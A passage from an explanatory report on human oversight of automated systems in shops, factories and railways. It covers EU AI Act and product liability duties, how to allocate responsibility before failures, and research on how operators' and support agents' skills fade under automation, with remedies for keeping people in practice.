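The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it at their workplace. These articles come close to Grote's principle, since a deployer may not name an overseer who has no power to intervene.

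However, they apply only to high-risk systems and are not yet in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and access to essential services have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026, and AI inside certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

The three sectors will feel these duties very differently:

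- **Customer service** mostly escapes them, because settling complaints about lamps is not a listed use. An agent that assesses whether a customer is creditworthy is high-risk, and so is software that monitors and evaluates the clerks' performance. The shop might therefore have stricter duties towards its own staff than towards its customers.
- **Factories** come under the Machinery Regulation instead, because the July changes moved machinery to the part of the Act where sector laws take over, as the Northern Ireland Assembly explains. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must carry over the design requirements, which include human oversight, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not on this list. A factory may thus buy a robot that somebody can oversee properly without having the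 Act's duty to appoint a competent person to do it, although general workplace safety law still applies.
- **Main-line railways** are also in the part of the Act that leaves the rules to sector law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expects the sector laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". The EU's main rail directive doesn't cover metros, so a driverless metro depends mostly on national rules.

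The same regulation narrows the meaning of a safety component, one of the tests for whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists users, improves performance or automates something. This resembles the railways' separation between ATO and train protection. But because the provider states the intended purpose, it has some incentive to describe a borderline product as a convenience.

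Two other duties already apply to the shop. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Tech Jacks Solutions noted in May that the negotiators had not changed this date. The July changes weakened the second duty, which is to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that employees who use AI understood it well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

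The revised Product Liability Directive is more important for injured people. EU countries must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by updates they control.

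A worker whose hand is crushed by a new cobot could therefore claim against its manufacturer without knowing which line of code failed. The directive closes much of the legal gap for injuries, but it won't help the 40 customers with dark lamps, who have to rely on the contract of sale. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not money owed to a customer. It also excludes property used only for business, so the factory can't use it to recover the cost of lamp housings that the robot has ruined.

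### Allocating the answers in advance

After a failure, each party has a reason to blame the others, so it is better to agree beforehand who is responsible for what. The table is a possible starting point for a GoA2 train, the cobot at station 6 and the refund agent. National law and the contracts can change the last row in particular.

| | Train with ATO and a driver | Robot cell | Refund agent |
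|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The infrastructure manager sets speeds and decides where ATO may drive; the train operator sets the driver's rules | The firm that installs the robot limits its speed and force; the factory decides which parts it handles | The service manager sets the refund cap and the rules for escalation |
| Who may stop it | The driver, without asking; traffic control | Anyone beside it; only trained staff restart it | The team leader, without asking |
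| Who explains a failure | The train operator, with data from the train and the track | The factory's safety manager, with the installer's records | The service manager, with logs from the supplier |
| Who pays first | The train operator compensates passengers | The employer or its accident insurer compensates the worker | The shop refunds the customer |
| Who may have to repay them | The infrastructure manager or a manufacturer | The manufacturer or installer | The supplier, if the contract allows it |
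| What the overseer answers for | Acting on what she could see, if she had time | Following the restart rules | Checking the cases she had time to check |

Under this allocation, the customers affected by the bad weekend go to the shop, which pays them and explains the refusals. The shop then asks the supplier about the update. The team leader answers for very little, because nothing on her screen distinguished the 40 refusals from the other decisions. The service manager answers for more, because she knew how many decisions there were and how little time she had allowed for checking them.

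The supplier's contract may undo part of this plan, because software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. A shop that pays 500 euros a month might therefore recover little after a serious failure. The shop could negotiate a higher limit, buy insurance or keep the agent's refund cap low. Before signing, it should also secure access to the logs, which the service manager needs to explain a refusal to a customer. Without that access, the shop should leave refusals to its clerks.

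## Keeping the skills that oversight needs

A shop that leaves refusals to its clerks needs clerks who can judge when to refuse a refund. If the refund agent settles nearly every claim for five years, some clerks will be out of practice, and those who joined later will never have learned to judge claims. Railways and factories that use people as the fallback face the same problem, which is much older than language models.

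### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators control temperatures, flows and levels. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

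Overseers get no practice at controlling the process between failures. When a process has to be brought to a new level, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and it settles quickly, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. Judging how much to adjust, and when, is the part of the skill that fades most without use. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may therefore control the plant like a beginner.

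An overseer's knowledge of the plant fades with disuse, because people most easily recall what they use often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for practice, since people understand and remember little of what they never apply.

Taking over is also harder than the old job. Something has usually gone wrong, so the normal adjustments may not work. If the level starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged a valve. She has to correct her own mistakes as well as the fault. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over needs to be more skilled than the average operator and have less other work to do.

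Calling a supervisor doesn't help an operator who is out of practice if the supervisor hasn't practised either. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Better automation gives operators even less practice at taking over. Suppose a plant with 20 operators needs 40 manual takeovers a year, or about two per operator. If an improved program cuts the plant's total to one a year, each operator can expect to take over once every 20 years. For this reason, Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

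Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, with no new measurements. It gives good reasons to expect skills to fade, but it does not show how quickly a train driver or a claims clerk would lose them.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and needing a new one

A driver who has braked trains by hand for 20 years may lose some of that skill after Automatic Train Operation (ATO) takes over. A colleague who starts work after the change may never develop it. Both cases count as deskilling, but they need different remedies. A few days of practice may restore the first driver's skill, while the second driver needs a full course and enough manual driving afterwards to retain what the course taught.

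Both drivers also need to diagnose ATO's faults and judge when to intervene, which the old job didn't require. Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues, who described the Dutch simulation, point out that knowledge of an older system helps when the new one works in a similar way, but can harm performance when it doesn't. In Washington, unnecessary interventions may explain some of the overruns.

### Train drivers and the transition to automation

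Lo and colleagues expect drivers to become less practised at controlling speed and to lose some of their route knowledge. They base this on published research and expert judgement, and did not test drivers' skills over time. They also warn that drivers trained to use ATO may forget how to supervise it if their railway has few trains equipped with it. A railway partway through the change to ATO could therefore have some drivers who are out of practice at driving and others who are out of practice at supervising.

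The 26 staff who took part in the Dutch simulation also chose the ten factors, out of 15, that mattered most to them in a move to ATO and ranked them. Of these staff, 22 gave usable answers. Drivers ranked the pace of the national rollout of new signalling first, then an ATO system that works well, sufficient training and, fourth, the risks of changing roles, including deskilling. Traffic and network controllers also ranked training third, but deskilling was not among their top five. This makes sense because ATO takes over the drivers' main task, not the controllers'.

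The ranking is only a rough guide to how much drivers worry about losing skills. The write-up lists five drivers in one place and seven in another, and either would be a very small sample. The questionnaire also combined deskilling with changes of role, so a driver who mainly feared for her job might have ranked the combined item just as high.

A review of 14 papers on similar transitions in rail, shipping and aviation gives deskilling even less prominence. Half of the papers named complex or uncertain systems as a barrier, and three named a lack of training, but only one named loss of skill. The low count may reflect when the studies were done more than how much deskilling matters. Staff still have their old skills when an organisation introduces a system, so a study of that period is unlikely to find deskilling.

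### Human readiness levels

Lo and colleagues recommend that railways assess whether people are ready for a new system as well as whether the technology is. Engineers have long rated technology on a scale of readiness levels from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Human readiness levels are a matching scale for how ready a technology is for people to use. The American National Standards Institute approved the standard for this scale in September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022).

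Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, set out the nine levels of both scales. The levels fall into three groups.

| Levels | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Engineers establish the principle and show that critical functions can work | Specialists study what people will have to do and set requirements that support them |
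| 4–6 | Engineers test components, then a prototype in a relevant setting | People try out parts of the task, then the full design in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7–9 | The prototype, then the finished system, works in real operation | Representative users work with the real system, and the organisation keeps monitoring how well people and system perform together |

A large gap between the two scores is a warning. Johnsen and Aminoff assessed an autonomous ferry project whose technology had reached level 4 or 5 but which had only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. Part of the gap arose because the team had done a lot of work on human factors without documenting it systematically. But the assessment led the project to define how it would measure factors such as operators' workload and situational awareness.

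The scale assesses the system more than the people who use it. A train could reach level 8 with experienced drivers in the cab and become harder to supervise ten years later, when most of them have retired. Level 9 requires continued monitoring, which a railway could use to check drivers' manual driving and fault diagnosis every year. The railway would need to report results for new and experienced drivers separately, because the new drivers' lack of practice might not show in an average.

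### Support staff who work with AI

Customer service has better measurements, and some of them are encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software company and its contractors. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An AI assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

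The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents received it during the study. The researchers compared changes in the work of agents who had received the assistant with changes among those who hadn't yet, adjusting for experience and the time of year. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from 2 to about 2.3. The increase was 30% for less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

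When the assistant broke down, agents remained more productive than they had been before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. This suggests that they had learned from its suggestions rather than only copying them. The developers had given extra weight to chats by top performers when they trained the assistant, so novices had been seeing good examples all day.

This is good evidence that AI can help people learn a job they are still doing. It is much weaker evidence about a shop where an AI agent settles refund claims by itself, because a new clerk there never sees most of the claims. Bainbridge noticed a related problem, that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out what to do. The support agents, though, still had to hold the conversation and decide whether each suggestion made sense.

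Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents for four weeks. All had less than a year's experience. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

Agents with access to the suggestions identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They used them in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would raise ratings by about 0.18 points. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the agents seem to have become quicker and more pleasant to deal with without solving more problems.

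The agents who had previously received the best ratings got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away in other chats when they used it, and suggest that it disrupted their way of working. This is a different problem from deskilling, since four weeks is a short time to lose a skill and the agents still had the assistant. The company gave the assistant to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so the researchers could not compare how the two groups would later work without it.

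How agents used the suggestions gives more reason for concern. Agents sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, and the share of chats with unchanged suggestions grew during the experiment. An agent may send a suggestion unchanged because she has checked it and agrees, or because clicking is easier than thinking it through. The company could find out which by occasionally asking her for a diagnosis before showing her the assistant's.

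Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top customer service agents followed the assistant more over time, although its advice slightly reduced the quality of their work. They worry that if experts contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

### The strain of handling only hard cases

The clerks who handle escalated claims do get practice, but on difficult cases. A Deloitte consultant told Customer Experience Dive that agents at some companies now get "edge case after edge case". The outlet also reports that agents risk burning out because they have no easy calls in between, and that 60% of employees don't want more complex tasks. ICMI, a trade organisation for contact centres, reports that average handling times are rising where AI has taken over routine calls.

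These are mostly the views of consultants and people in the trade, so they don't show how common the strain is. To illustrate the effect on staffing, suppose a centre receives 100,000 calls a month averaging six minutes each, or 10,000 hours of work. If AI takes 60% of the calls and the rest average nine minutes, staff still need 6,000 hours. Their workload falls by only 40%, and the centre no longer has the easy calls it used to train beginners.

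High turnover makes the lack of easy calls a bigger problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 6% (0.4³) of today's staff would remain after three years. In practice, new staff probably leave sooner and more of the experienced ones stay. Even so, a shop has more reason to worry that new clerks will never learn how to judge a broken lamp than that current ones will forget.

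### Factory operators and borrowed evidence

The most relevant evidence from factories comes from the studies Bainbridge's paper draws on. Comparisons of process operators led to her point that experienced operators control a process smoothly, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. A preliminary study from 1979 found that operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they could control the process well and had varied work. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators would otherwise switch to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, though switching to manual may also have kept the operators in practice.

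None of this measures how the same operators' skills change over several years of automation. ENEOS Materials could measure this at Yokkaichi by having operators control the column's liquid level on a simulator every six months and recording how far the level strays from the target.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who usually let automation do the flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

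If train drivers are like pilots, a railway that only checks whether they can still brake smoothly will miss the more serious loss. But pilots usually fly at least part of each take-off and landing by hand, while some train drivers may use automatic train operation (ATO) for whole journeys, so the drivers' manual skills could fade more.

Medicine provides a more recent and more disputed example. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

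A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study was observational and compared different patients before and after. Critics also pointed out that the centres were doing many more examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Each period lasted only three months, a short time for doctors with thousands of examinations behind them to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI looking with them and searched less carefully without it. A change of habit would still harm patients, but it might be quicker to reverse.

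### Ways to keep people in practice

The most direct remedy is to **schedule some manual work**. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift. If operators at Yokkaichi ran the valves for one hour of every eight and did as well as before, the plant would lose an eighth of its reported 40% steam saving, so its steam use would rise by about 8%. Quality might also suffer, but these losses seem acceptable if they keep operators able to take over.

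A shop could send its clerks a random sample of easy claims. In the earlier cost example, an easy claim cost about $4.29 to settle by hand and $1.00 with the system, before counting errors, so sending clerks 500 of these claims a month would cost about $1,650 extra. The shop would also get the data it needs to compare its clerks with the agent. However, this remedy gives people practice in ordinary work, and they will have to take over when something is wrong.

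**Simulator drills** can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real system. Bainbridge argues that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A railway that expects drivers to brake within seconds therefore has to pay for realistic equipment and for the hours drivers spend away from their trains. A plant may be able to save money by having operators practise on a simulation it already has, such as the one the program at Yokkaichi learned on.

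No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general ways of solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault. She also warns against relying on written procedures, which can't cover everything. It makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to think when a problem isn't covered.

**Rotation** moves people between automated and manual work. A railway could roster drivers on a line without automatic train operation for one week in six, and a shop could move clerks between escalated claims and ordinary ones, which would also give them a rest from angry customers. The difficulties are mainly planning the rota and keeping people qualified for two jobs. The argument for rotation is the same as for scheduled manual work, but rotation is impossible once no manual lines remain.

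An organisation can also **leave people with real decisions**. Dettling and colleagues propose dividing AI into small units that people direct. Their method for choosing those units has not yet been tested. Researchers interview staff and break the job down into goals and smaller tasks. Starting with the smallest tasks, they hand one to AI only if its purpose is clear, people can follow how it works, and it combines easily with other tasks without overloading anyone. Rail controllers would then get daily practice in setting the strategy.

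This takes extra design time and may be less efficient than letting the system decide everything. It also protects only the skills people keep using. A controller who always lets software list the trains affected by a blockage will get better at choosing between plans, but may struggle to make the list herself if the software fails.

New staff need **a way to become experts** once automated systems do the easy work. A shop could have each new clerk settle ordinary claims for her first six months, with an assistant that shows its answer only after she has given hers. This would cost the shop more than having the agent settle them. The study of the software company's assistant suggests that AI can speed up this kind of learning, though it didn't test delayed answers. Employees who improve a chatbot, like those at the heating equipment maker, may also learn from doing so, but somebody first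 has to teach them enough to recognise a wrong answer.

Most organisations would do better to combine manual work, drills and training than to rely on any one of them. Manual work keeps ordinary skills fresh, and drills prepare people for failures. Lo and colleagues advise railways to develop the training alongside the technology and complete it before the system enters service. Skills fade afterwards, so the budget also has to cover refresher training for as long as people are expected to take over when the system fails.

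### Skills an organisation can let go

Keeping every old skill would be wasteful. If a system can stop safely without human help, its overseers may not need to know how to do its job. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. She also thinks failures that become dangerous within seconds need a reliable automatic response, because no amount of practice would make a person fast enough.

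A shop might not need clerks who can judge small claims when its agent breaks down. Suppose the agent fails for a day and the shop pays all 500 claims below 50 euros. If the average claim is 30 euros and the agent would have rightly refused 10% of the claims, the shop loses 1,500 euros. A few such days a year would probably cost less than keeping a team in practice.

But the shop would still need somebody who can judge whether the agent's routine decisions are right. Watching for breakdowns would not have revealed the mistake about dark lamps, because the agent was running normally. An organisation can let a skill go only if people no longer need it to check, repair, improve or take over from the system.

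The safe state also has to last until help arrives. An unattended metro can do without driving skills if a stopped train is safe, staff can reach the passengers in time, and the railway has another way to move the train. These conditions have to hold even when many trains stop at once or the network that remote operators depend on fails. The column at Yokkaichi doesn't currently meet comparable conditions, because its fallback is an experienced operator controlling the valves manually.

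Before giving up a skill, an organisation should rehearse a serious failure without the people who have that skill. If the rehearsal goes badly, those people are still there to take over. Keeping a few of them in practice for several years afterwards would also be sensible, because rare failures may not show up in a short period and training new experts could take longer than the organisation can wait.
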